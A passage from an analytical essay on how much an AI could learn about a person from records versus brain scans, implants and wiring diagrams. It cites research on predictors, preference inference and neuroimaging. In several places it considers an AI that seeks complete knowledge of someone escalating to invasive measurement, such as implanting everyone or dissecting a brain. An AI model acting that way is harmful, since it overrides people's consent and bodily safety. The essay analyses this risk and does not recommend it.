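On average, that is all a predictor has to keep from the ten years. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states predict as well as complete histories, that no equally predictive summary has lower entropy, and that any summary matching them in both respects is essentially the same summary with different labels.

Someone with a narrower goal can remember even less. Two histories might lead to the same prediction for tomorrow but different predictions for next month, perhaps because Ana's bus pass is about to expire in one of them. The histories belong to different causal states, but a planner who only schedules tomorrow's buses can merge them.

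These proofs assume that the pattern of behaviour stays the same over time, which people's behaviour often doesn't. They also assume that the observer has nothing to go on except the past behaviour. A summary could therefore contain everything useful in Ana's log and still fall short of predictive sufficiency, which requires that no other measurement M would improve the prediction:

H(Y | T) = H(Y | T, M)

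### The simplest machine and the real one

Together, the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form what physicists call an ε-machine. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes it as a system's "unique optimal predictor of minimal size" and compares it to the system's equations of motion. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats predicting a process as effectively the same as reproducing it. On this view, the best possible predictor of Ana might seem to describe how she works.

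But Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a deliberately weak sense, to mean only that one kind of event regularly follows another. They also note that anyone could add internal states to a process without changing what an observer sees. The ε-machine is the simplest machine that would produce the behaviour, but there is no reason to expect a brain to produce its behaviour in the simplest way.

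Mechanistic completeness would mean knowing what the parts of Ana's brain are, what state each is in, and how they act on one another. Someone who knew all this could in principle work out what she would do in every possible situation, apart from chance. An observer who knew only her behaviour in every possible situation could work out the mechanism only if no other mechanism would produce the same behaviour, and usually others would.

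The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Suppose a sealed box has a lamp and one button, which switches the lamp on and off. The box might have two internal states, one with the lamp on and one with it off. It might instead have four states arranged in a ring, each press moving to the next, with the lamp off in the first and third and on in the second and fourth. No sequence of presses can distinguish these two designs, but anyone who opened the box could see which one it had.

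Moore also proved that no finite experiment can rule out every machine that would behave differently later. After a thousand presses, the box might still contain a counter that jams the lamp on the next press. The experimenter can exclude this only by assuming a limit on how many states the box has. Similarly, ten years of Ana's bus trips can't rule out that she would react unexpectedly to something that has never happened to her.

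Even someone who has the full design of a machine may be unable to find out what state it is in. This box has two buttons:

| State | Lamp | After pressing red | After pressing blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | State 4 | State 3 |
| 2 | Off | State 1 | State 3 |
| 3 | Off | State 4 | State 4 |
| 4 | On | State 2 | State 2 |

If the lamp is off, the box is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing red lights the lamp if the box was in state 1 or 3, but it moves the box to state 4 in both cases, so no later press can reveal which it was. Pressing blue lights the lamp only if the box was in state 3, but it moves the box to state 3 from either state 1 or state 2, so no later press can tell those two apart. Each test destroys the information the other would have revealed. An experimenter with two identical boxes could press red on one and blue on the other, and the two results together would identify the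 original state.

A person can hear a piece of news for the first time only once. If an AI told Ana about free buses to see her reaction, it could no longer find out how she would have reacted to a fare rise without having heard that news. An exact copy of Ana would solve the problem, but the AI couldn't make one without already having most of the knowledge it was looking for.

### Different minds, same behaviour

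Psychologists faced a version of this question in the 1970s. Some thought that when people picture a chessboard, the mind stores something like a picture. Others thought it stores abstract statements, such as that the knight attacks the king. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right. Any prediction depends on both how the mind stores information and how it uses that information, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

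Suppose one theory is that people store a picture x and turn it in their heads with an operation f. A rival theorist can replace each picture with a list of statements g(x) that contains exactly the same information, and replace the turning with

f*(s) = g(f(g⁻¹(s)))

This operation converts the statements s back into a picture, rotates it, and converts the result into statements again. Both theories then predict the same answer to every possible question.

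People take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object when one is turned further from the other. We would expect this if they rotated a mental picture, but also if the mind updated a list of statements about the object a few degrees at a time.

Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem Anderson had proved didn't support his conclusion, and that his argument contained five fallacies. Under the mimicking theory, the mind has to keep converting between formats, so it would have to be implausibly fast to match people's response times. Anderson accepted that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice, but expected that it would take "decisive physiological data" to establish which format the mind uses. This gives an AI that seeks complete knowledge a reason to look inside brains, though it could study volunteers.

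Behaviour also leaves open what a person is trying to do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function R scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, including whatever mistakes the person tends to make. An observer sees only the result, a policy π that specifies what the person does in each situation:

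π = p(R)

Suppose Ana leaves home at 8:05 every morning and just misses the 8:10 bus. She may want to catch it but underestimate the walk, or she may plan perfectly and prefer the emptier 8:20 bus. An absurd explanation fits just as well, in which Ana wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always chooses the worst action by her own standards.

Preferring simple accounts, which is how scientists normally rule out absurd ones, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd accounts are about as simple as any that fit Ana's behaviour. For example, one could claim that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. This requires little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas the sensible account also has to separate her wants from her mistakes.

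An observer has to make assumptions about what people want. People make such assumptions all the time. If Ana swears as the bus pulls away, they will conclude that she meant to catch it. An AI could learn to draw the same conclusion, since written records are full of people discussing one another's mistakes. A brain scan wouldn't remove the need for assumptions, because someone would still have to decide which brain activity counted as wanting and which as error.

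### Predicting orbits without gravity

Something much simpler than a brain can also be predictable to an observer who doesn't know its mechanism. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

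F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also discover the gravitational force behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

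The researchers then trained the model a little further on examples of the true forces and tested its predictions for the rest. A model that had learned gravity should have needed few examples, but this one's predictions were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five, the force didn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

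A model may learn only as much about a system as it needs to predict it. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in models trained on the board game Othello. When the models reconstructed the board from the moves so far, they often made errors, but their boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found part of the reason for the failure with orbits. The original model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and had to learn which bins were next to each other. They gave a model continuous positions instead, and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. This model predicted well, but internally it represented the dimensions of the ellipse, as Kepler would have. It represented the force precisely only when they limited its input to the last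 two positions.

The model that used ellipses also predicted better, because a curve fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Training that rewarded only accurate prediction would therefore have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues suspect that knowing the mechanism helps in situations unlike anything in the training data. If the sun suddenly doubled in mass, for example, the old ellipses would no longer fit, but Newton's law would give the new orbits.

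Neither study shows that the records lacked information about the mechanism. Newton worked out gravity from observations of the planets, and the model given two positions at a time learned the force from the same kind of data. So when a model predicts people without representing how they work, the reason may be that its training didn't reward learning this. But gravity is a very favourable case, since one short formula covers every planet. The researchers also knew the formula in advance and could look for it inside the model, whereas nobody has an equivalent formula for Ana.

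### Does Centaur explain anything?

Psychologists are having a similar argument about Centaur, the model that predicted people's choices better than nearly all the theories designed for the same experiments. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified model of human thought. They reported that training it on human choices also made its internal activity match people's brain scans more closely.

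In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur doesn't work the way people do. In their tests it could recall 256 digits, when most people manage about seven, and it could produce reaction times of a millisecond.

The tests with digits show that Centaur predicts badly in some experiments, which more training might correct. But if it then stopped at seven digits, that wouldn't mean it had acquired anything like human memory. People stop there because they can't remember more, while Centaur could have the whole list in its input and still give the wrong answer because people usually do.

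A good predictor can still help someone find an explanation. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler theory got wrong, and used them to revise the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The revised theory is an understandable rule for choosing between products, and the researchers found it without new brain measurements. Anderson's argument still applies, because many different arrangements of cells could carry out the rule.

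### An information budget

Rough numbers give an idea of how much more there might be to know about a brain than behaviour could reveal. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimated that people act at about 10 bits per second, based on tasks such as typing and playing video games. Over 80 years of 16-hour days, that comes to

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 80 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits

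Estimates of how much information a brain can hold usually start with its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in rats and concluded that they come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse that can take any of 26 sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. If a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses of the same kind, they could hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

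In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer estimated how fast people take information into long-term memory when they read or look at pictures, allowed for forgetting, and arrived at a lifetime total of about 10⁹ bits.

| Quantity | Bits | As computer storage |
|---|---|---|
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | 10⁹ | About 125 megabytes |
| A lifetime of behaviour, at 10 bits per second | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | About 2 gigabytes |
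| The capacity of all the synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | About 60 terabytes |

A record can't reveal more bits about a brain than it contains. If Ana's synapses held 5 × 10¹⁴ independent bits, a flawless log of everything she did in 80 years would leave more than 99.99% of them unknown. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second covers what people do on purpose and leaves out details such as the tremor in a hand, so the log could contain more bits than their figure suggests. But it would need about 28,000 times as many to match her synapses.

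The synaptic figure is a capacity, though, and most of that capacity may make no difference to behaviour, just as a 60-terabyte disk may hold only one short file. The sizes of different synapses may be correlated, so that they store the same information many times over, and some may reflect accidents of growth. Many arrangements of synapses may also produce identical behaviour, as the two lamp boxes did. Landauer's figure is nearly half a million times smaller than the capacity, although his method probably missed some of what people learn, such as physical skills.

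His figure is also smaller than the figure for behaviour, so a lifetime of behaviour could in principle express everything a person remembers. In practice people repeat themselves, and saying good morning every day for 80 years reveals little more than saying it for a week. Some memories would show only in situations that never come up. An AI trying to predict Ana might still need only a tiny fraction of the information her synapses could hold, but one seeking complete knowledge of her would need the size of every synapse, including those that never affected anything she did.

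### Rebuilding a person from records

Some philosophers and futurists have asked whether records could be enough to bring someone back. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this reconstructive uploading. Uploading normally means copying a brain into a computer, for example by freezing it, slicing it and recording how the neurons connect. In reconstructive uploading, an AI would instead work from what the person left behind, such as medical data, genetic material, video, writings and other people's testimony.

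Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI could perhaps reconstruct much of a person from limited records, because there are only so many ways a human can be built. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might get close to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts do the same jobs as the parts of the original brain, which would be close to mechanistic completeness. But his records include brain scans, so his argument doesn't imply that writings and video would be enough on their own. He is also unsure whether the result would be the same person, as if waking from a long coma, or only a copy.

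In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov discuss how someone could prepare for what they call indirect mind uploading. The person could record constant audio and video, and add deliberate self-description, such as memoirs, psychological tests and accounts of dreams. Turchin and Chernyakov expect these records to fill tens of terabytes. That is comparable to the estimated capacity of the brain's synapses, but much of the data would describe the person's surroundings rather than the person.

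Turchin and Chernyakov describe two ways an AI could use the collection. It could predict the person's behaviour from past behaviour, much as the language model GPT-3 continues a text, or it could simulate the person's whole life. The simulation might start from the person's DNA and early surroundings and be corrected whenever it departed from the known facts. They also describe a lower standard, which any mind that met the relatives' expectations would satisfy. A good digital twin could meet that standard regardless of how it worked internally.

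They suggest filling gaps in the records at random. If all that survives of a man's name is John S—, and he was either Smith or Simpson, a random generator picks one. They argue that this loses nothing overall if there are parallel universes, since the other John existed in one of them. But a random pick wouldn't tell us which John lived in this universe. With 100 such gaps, each with two equally likely answers, the chance of filling them all correctly would be about one in 10³⁰.

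The number of gaps would depend on how closely human traits are connected. In *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)*, a blog post about a conversation on reconstruction, one participant makes a comparison with an alien engineer who builds a car after watching videos of cars. The engineer might include an internal combustion engine even though no video showed one, because everything else about the car pointed to it. The post's author suggests that people might likewise develop from something like 400,000 seeds with a few possible values each. If each had two values, that would be 400,000 bits, which someone acting at 10 bits per second could in principle reveal in about 11 hours. The author thinks it equally possible that people have many parts that vary independently, so that knowing some would reveal little about the others. The alien might also build an electric car that drove the same way.

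In the comments, a reader who could still picture some of the people at the gym the day before doubted that anyone could reconstruct that memory from an online footprint and friends' recollections. Someone replied that it would be fine to wake up without such details. They often don't matter for predicting behaviour either, because if Ana never sees those people again, remembering their faces may never affect what she does. But an AI seeking complete knowledge of her would still need the memory. Footage from the gym could show who was there, but it might not show whom she noticed.

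The post mentions other losses that could matter more, including opinions a person never found a reason to voice and things that affected only a relationship with someone who has also died. While Ana is alive, an AI could learn many of these by asking her. If she died without telling anyone, her brain might hold the only remaining trace of them.

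## What does measuring the brain reveal that records do not?

Ana's brain may hold memories and opinions that appear nowhere in her records, but an AI would gain from measuring it only if the measurement could identify them. Current methods range from scanning volunteers, which leaves them unharmed, to slicing the brains of dead animals. These methods reveal very different things, and the more invasive ones don't always reveal more of what might be useful to an AI.

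### Scans and differences between people

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner can take two main kinds of picture. A structural scan shows the brain's anatomy, such as the thickness of the cortex, its folded outer layer. A functional scan (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes where nerve cells have been active. Researchers can also scan someone who is lying still to calculate resting-state connectivity, a measure of which regions tend to become active together.

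Researchers have long looked for features of these scans that correlate with a person's intelligence or mental health. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) measured the strength of these links in three collections of scans from about 50,000 people. The main analysis covered 3,928 American children aged nine and ten. The median correlation between a single brain feature and one of 41 measures of the children's abilities, mental health and background was 0.01. Only the strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that was replicated in a second group of children was 0.16.

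Earlier studies had often reported correlations above 0.2, but the typical study scanned only about 25 people. In a sample that small, chance can shift a correlation by 0.5 in either direction. Researchers then tend to publish only the large correlations.

Combining many features works better. The best such prediction that Marek and colleagues found was of crystallized intelligence, roughly the knowledge a person has built up, with a correlation of 0.39. We can convert correlations into bits if both quantities roughly follow a bell curve. A measurement that correlates at r with some trait then provides

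−½ log₂(1 − r²) bits

of information about it. That comes to 0.02 bits for a correlation of 0.16 and 0.12 bits for 0.39. By the same formula, one earlier answer to a survey question, which correlated at 0.612 with the same person's later answer, provides about 0.34 bits about that later answer.

In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that studies combining many brain features don't always need thousands of people. But a link can be easy to replicate and still reveal little about any one person.

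More scanning does improve predictions. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted people's general cognitive ability from functional scans. A model trained on 14-minute scans of 200 people reached a correlation of 0.33. Training on 700 people raised this to 0.45, and scanning the original 200 for 58 minutes each raised it to 0.40. For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total scanning time, so each doubling added about the same amount. An AI could keep improving its predictions this way, but each further gain of the same size would take about twice as much extra scanning as the last.

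Better scanners might help too, because resting-state connectivity is a noisy measure. In the three collections, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same person ranged from 0.39 to 0.79. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because cortical thickness is only weakly related to how people think and feel, even though repeated measurements of it correlate at more than 0.96.

Some of what brain scans reveal can also be learned from cheaper sources. *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* reports that age, gender and the volume inside the skull predicted behaviour better than any of the functional features the researchers tried. Of these three, age and gender can be read from a driving licence.

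### Scans against questionnaires

Studies that gave the same people both scans and questionnaires provide the best evidence of what a scan adds to what Ana could tell us.

In *Multimodal phenotypic classification of generalized anxiety and panic using structural MRI data*, Gutzeit, Weiß and colleagues (2026) used data from 26,378 German adults to try to identify those with significant anxiety symptoms or panic attacks. Their models used 246 measurements of brain structure, eight facts participants had supplied about themselves (including age, sex, smoking, stress, depressive symptoms and childhood trauma), or both. The researchers scored each model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

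| What the model used | AUC for anxiety symptoms | AUC for panic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 246 brain measurements | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Eight facts from questionnaires | 0.973 | 0.933 |
| Both | 0.959 | 0.876 |

Extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse, so the combined models scored lower because it is hard to learn from 246 mostly unhelpful measurements. For anxiety, adding the scans raised the share of people without symptoms whom the model correctly identified from 89.5% to 90.7%, but lowered the share of people with symptoms whom it correctly identified from 91.0% to 87.3%.

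The design of the comparison favours the questionnaires. The researchers measured anxiety with a questionnaire too, and some of its questions resemble those about depression. They also adjusted the brain measurements for age, sex, smoking and childhood trauma, all of which the questionnaire model could use. And they used only structural scans, which do not measure brain activity.

Predicting future problems is a harder test. In *Predicting the onset of mental health problems in adolescents*, Hou, Mortel and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which children who were well at nine or ten would develop one of six kinds of problem within two years. Predictions from a questionnaire filled in by parents had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.87, while those from brain scans alone, including functional scans, stayed below 0.6. The same questionnaire was later used to identify the children who had developed problems,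 so a parent who worries a lot could have given high scores both times. But the questions that best predicted a problem were mostly different from those that defined it.

*Population modeling with machine learning can enhance measures of mental health* (Dadi, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2021) came closest to measuring what a brain scan adds to what people report about themselves. It used scans and self-reports from several thousand people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Adding the scans slightly improved predictions of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but did not consistently improve predictions of neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions.

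The scans clearly improved predictions of age. Ana's age is known without a scan, but if her brain looked ten years older than she was, that could be a sign of physical or cognitive decline that she had not reported and that was missing from her records. Scans may therefore be most useful for finding what has gone wrong in a brain. Marek and colleagues also note that studies of brain damage find much larger effects than studies of ordinary differences between people.

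### A few brains and a whole market

Brain activity has sometimes predicted behaviour when people's own choices did not. In neuroforecasting, researchers scan a small group of people as they consider products, then use the scans to predict how popular the products will be with everyone else.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, compared how well a small group's choices and brain activity predicted the choices of a larger group. In one experiment, 37 people in a scanner decided whether to fund various crowdfunding projects, and 2,956 people online made the same decisions. The scanned group's choices accounted for 10% of the variation in the projects' popularity online, while activity in two regions of their brains accounted for 25%. In the other experiment, 40 people in a scanner and 992 online chose which videos to watch. The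 scanned group's choices accounted for 0.5% of the variation in the videos' popularity online, while their brain activity accounted for 22%.

The useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that is involved in early emotional reactions. Genevsky and colleagues explain its success by splitting the value U that a person i sees in an option o into two parts:

U(i, o) = V(o) + V(i, o)

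V(o) is an option's appeal to people in general, and V(i, o) is what a particular person adds to or subtracts from that appeal. The accumbens seems to respond mainly to the shared appeal. A person's choice reflects both, and 37 people are too few for their individual differences to cancel out.

This would explain why the scans helped most when the scanned group was unlike the market. The scanned group's choices predicted popularity among the quarter of online funders most like them almost as well as their brain activity did (19% against 21%). Among the quarter least like them, the figures were 8% and 23%. In the video experiment, however, the scanned group's choices predicted poorly even for people like them.

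A company launching a product might find this useful. An AI that could question a few hundred people online would probably need a scanner less, since a larger and more varied group would also average out people's peculiarities. The signal works because people share it, so it is little help in learning what sets Ana apart. Activity in the second region, the medial prefrontal cortex, helped predict what each scanned person would choose but did not predict the market.

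### Implants and the next second

A typical fMRI scan divides the brain into cubes about two millimetres across, each containing a great many nerve cells, and the changes in blood that it detects take several seconds to follow the cells' activity. Electrodes inside the brain can record single cells millisecond by millisecond. Surgeons implant them only for medical reasons, so nearly everything we know from them comes from patients.

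Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, studied 12 people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Their doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The patients watched a hand sweep around a clock face and pressed a key whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the hand had been when they first felt the urge to press. On average, they placed the urge about 0.2 seconds before the press.

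Some of the 1,019 neurons the researchers recorded began to change their firing rate about 1.5 seconds before the reported urge. Using 256 neurons in an area that helps plan movement, they could predict the decision with more than 80% accuracy 0.7 seconds before the patient reported being aware of it. People can't time their own urges precisely, so the exact interval is uncertain.

An implant can predict that a patient will press a button before the patient knows it, so neither a record nor an interview could have revealed this. A year of Ana's messages might show that she tends to press buttons impatiently, but not that she will press one in the next second. An implant can therefore predict some of what looks like chance in the records.

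The prediction comes about 0.9 seconds before anyone watching the patient would see the key go down, so it has value only to someone who can use that interval. It might help an engineer designing a brake pedal, but not a planner deciding how many buses to run. No one can collect this information in advance, so an AI could have it for everybody, all the time, only by putting implants in everybody and leaving them there.

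Some recent brain implants decode speech. An early system produced 62 words per minute from the brain of a person who could not speak intelligibly, but got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. A later system with the same size vocabulary got 97.5% of words right over more than eight months. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. He used the device on his own for two years with 99% accuracy, according to Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026).

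In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that a woman with motor neuron disease had used its fully implanted device to talk to her grandchildren on the phone, choosing her own words.

These implants decode words that a person is trying to say. A microphone would pick up the same words from someone who can speak, without surgery. The implants let paralysed people leave records again, by revealing what they would have said aloud if their muscles had worked. The user also has to cooperate, because researchers train the decoder by asking the person to attempt known sentences. Extracting a secret from someone who was trying to keep it would be much harder.

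### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even 256 electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons, and they don't show how those neurons are connected. To see every connection, researchers have to destroy the tissue. They preserve it with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from one slice to the next. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.

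In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, so its brain activity should be among the easiest to predict from wiring alone. Randi and colleagues tested such predictions in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate single neurons in living worms and watched which other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from those predicted by models based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch, and these signals leave no connection visible under a microscope. The measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

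A diagram also leaves out how each cell behaves. Suppose it shows that neuron A has ten connections to neuron B. A alone can make B fire if B needs at least eight signals at once, but not if it needs twelve. Two brains with identical diagrams could therefore behave differently.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar examined how serious this problem is. They simulated one network, the teacher, and trained a second, the student, with the same wiring but unknown cell properties. Even when the student learned the teacher's task, its neurons often behaved differently from the teacher's. But when the researchers also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to match too. In a densely connected network, each neuron's activity depends on many others,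 so recordings from a few limit what the rest could be doing. These were simulations, and a real brain also has the drifting chemicals that Randi and colleagues found.

Simulations based on larger wiring diagrams have had some success. In 2024 a large collaboration completed a diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation that gave every neuron the same simple properties, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in tasting sugar and starting to feed. Feeding may be a favourable case, because the path from the tongue to the muscles is short and much the same in every fly, whereas Ana's reasons for taking the bus depend on what has happened to her.

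Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains roughly half a billion connections. Before killing the animal, they recorded tens of thousands of the neurons in that cube while the mouse watched videos. They had to record first because no one can measure how the cells respond once the brain has been sliced. If an AI wanted to know how Ana works and went straight to dissecting her brain, it would lack the recordings it needed to make sense of the wiring diagram.

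Nobody is close to doing any of this for a whole human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on copying brains into computers, and probably no more than 5,000 including related fields. An AI with far more labour might progress much faster. It could practise on animals and donated brains for a long time before studying a living person would add anything.

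### Predicting brains that nobody has scanned

Researchers at Meta train models to predict how a brain will respond to a video, a sound or a text, which lets them learn something about people's brains without scanning them. The first model, from d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues' *TRIBE* (2025), won a competition in which 263 teams predicted brain responses to films. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, TRIBE v2.

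TRIBE v2 first passes a film through existing AI models of text, sound and video, which had learned from ordinary records. It then converts those models' internal activity into a predicted fMRI scan. It had to learn this conversion from real scans, about 450 hours of them from 25 people. Four of those people supplied 269 of the hours, an average of 67 each.

The researchers then tested the model on 695 other people. In the data with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical member's own scan. A model can match the average better than a real scan does because one person's scan is full of noise and personal quirks, while the model has learned the patterns common to many hours of scans.

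It also reproduced the results of some classic experiments. When the researchers fed it pictures of faces, places and written words, it predicted extra activity in the brain regions that respond to each in real people. An AI could run thousands of such experiments in a day without recruiting anyone, although it would need a few real scans to check any new result.

But a prediction for the group leaves out most of what happens in one person's brain. Suppose a person's scan is the sum of a response that everyone shares, a personal response and noise, all unrelated to one another. The squared correlation between that scan and the average of a large group is then the shared response's part of the variance:

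r² = Var(shared) / Var(whole scan)

A typical person's brain scans correlate with the group average at about r = 0.2, so the two share roughly 4% of their variance. The other 96% is noise or specific to that person, and even a perfect model of the average would reveal none of it. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 a little further on up to an hour of someone's own scans, it predicted that person's responses better. Some of what is specific to a person can therefore be learned, but only by scanning that person.

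A predicted scan of Ana also couldn't give an AI any information about her that wasn't already in the film and the model the AI used to calculate it. The prediction could still be useful if it brought out something the AI had overlooked.

One attempt to use predicted scans in this way failed. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the overall strength of the brain response predicted by TRIBE did not identify the moments of a video that viewers watch again. But that signal combines the whole cortex and leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the region beneath the cortex that provided the useful signal in neuroforecasting. TRIBE v2 does cover such deep regions, though it predicts them only a third to a half as well as the cortex.

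These models weaken the case for scanning everyone, since scans of 25 volunteers were enough to predict much of what hundreds of other brains have in common. They also weaken the claim that ordinary records are enough, because TRIBE v2 could not have learned where in the brain a face registers from any quantity of text and video. Someone had to lie in a scanner first, just as some worms, flies and mice had to die for their wiring diagrams. Once researchers publish such measurements, they become records too, and a later AI can learn from them without measuring anyone. More scanning might still help, since d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of scanning per person, with no sign of levelling off.

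## Does the pursuit of information run out or lead to more invasive measurement?

If an AI keeps reading Ana's messages, it will eventually learn almost nothing from each new one. It might then lose interest in her or look for another way to measure her. Which it does depends on why it wanted the information and whether it still has uncertainty about her that more messages won't reduce.

### A limited supply of bits

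Suppose an AI is considering several hypotheses about why Ana takes the bus, and gives each hypothesis h a probability w(h). Its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, H(w), and seeing a result e would change them to w(h|e). The expected information gain is then

gain = H(w) − Σₑ P(e) H(w|e)

where P(e) is the probability the AI gives to each possible result.

With eight equally likely explanations, the AI starts with three bits of uncertainty. If Ana is afraid of driving in four of them, finding out whether she is afraid yields one bit and leaves two. Write H₀ for the uncertainty at the start and Hₙ for the average uncertainty after n observations. The total gain the AI can expect is

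(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

because everything between H₀ and Hₙ cancels. Hₙ can't be negative, so the total can't exceed H₀. An AI with three bits of uncertainty can't expect to gain more than three bits, whatever instruments it builds.

The gain can also run out while some uncertainty remains, as with the two lamp boxes that no sequence of button presses can tell apart.

There may be no limit to the information an AI could gain by measuring a continuous quantity. It could measure the thickness of Ana's cortex to more and more decimal places, and each extra digit would add about 3.3 bits. The argument above no longer holds because the version of entropy used for continuous quantities can be negative, as Krause and Guestrin note in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012). Most of those digits would make no difference to what Ana did,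 but an AI that valued bits for their own sake would still try to measure them.

### Why the next record usually teaches less

An AI that asks Ana's friends about her will probably learn more from the first friend than from the fiftieth. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing return submodularity. Let F(A) be the information gained from a set of observations A, and let B be a larger set that includes all of A. Then F is submodular if, for any further observation x,

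F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B)

In other words, x adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one.

Krause and Guestrin proved that information gain has this property if the observations are independent of one another once we know the facts they are about. Thermometers around a building meet this condition if each makes its own errors, because their readings are then related only through the temperatures they measure. An AI that always takes the most informative observation next will then obtain at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same size would provide. When observations differ in cost, Krause and Guestrin's method compares the information gained per unit of cost. An AI using it would start with cheap records and turn to a brain scanner only when the scanner offered more information for its cost than another record did.

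But returns don't always diminish. Krause and Guestrin give the example of two fair coins and the question of whether they landed the same way up. The first coin you look at gives no information about the answer, so all of it comes from the second. Similarly, someone may need both an encrypted diary and its key to learn anything from either.

Good records could give the AI more reason to scan Ana's brain, because they could make the scan more informative. A wiring diagram of a brain is hard to interpret without recordings of the same brain at work. Similarly, a pattern in Ana's scan might mean nothing until the AI knew from her messages what she had been thinking about.

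### When knowing more changes nothing

An AI that wants information only to make better decisions will often stop much earlier, when the value of information reaches zero. For any observation, that value is

value = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a|e) − maxₐ U(a)

U(a) is the payoff the AI expects from action a given what it knows now, U(a|e) is the payoff it would expect after seeing the result e, and max means it picks the best action available.

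Suppose an AI has to decide whether to send an extra bus. It loses 100 points if it sends a bus that nobody needs and 300 if it fails to send one that people need. If the chance that people will need the bus is 50%, the AI loses 50 points on average by sending it and 150 by not sending it, so it sends the bus. A perfect forecast would save the AI 50 points on average. The AI should decide not to send the bus only if the chance falls below 25%.

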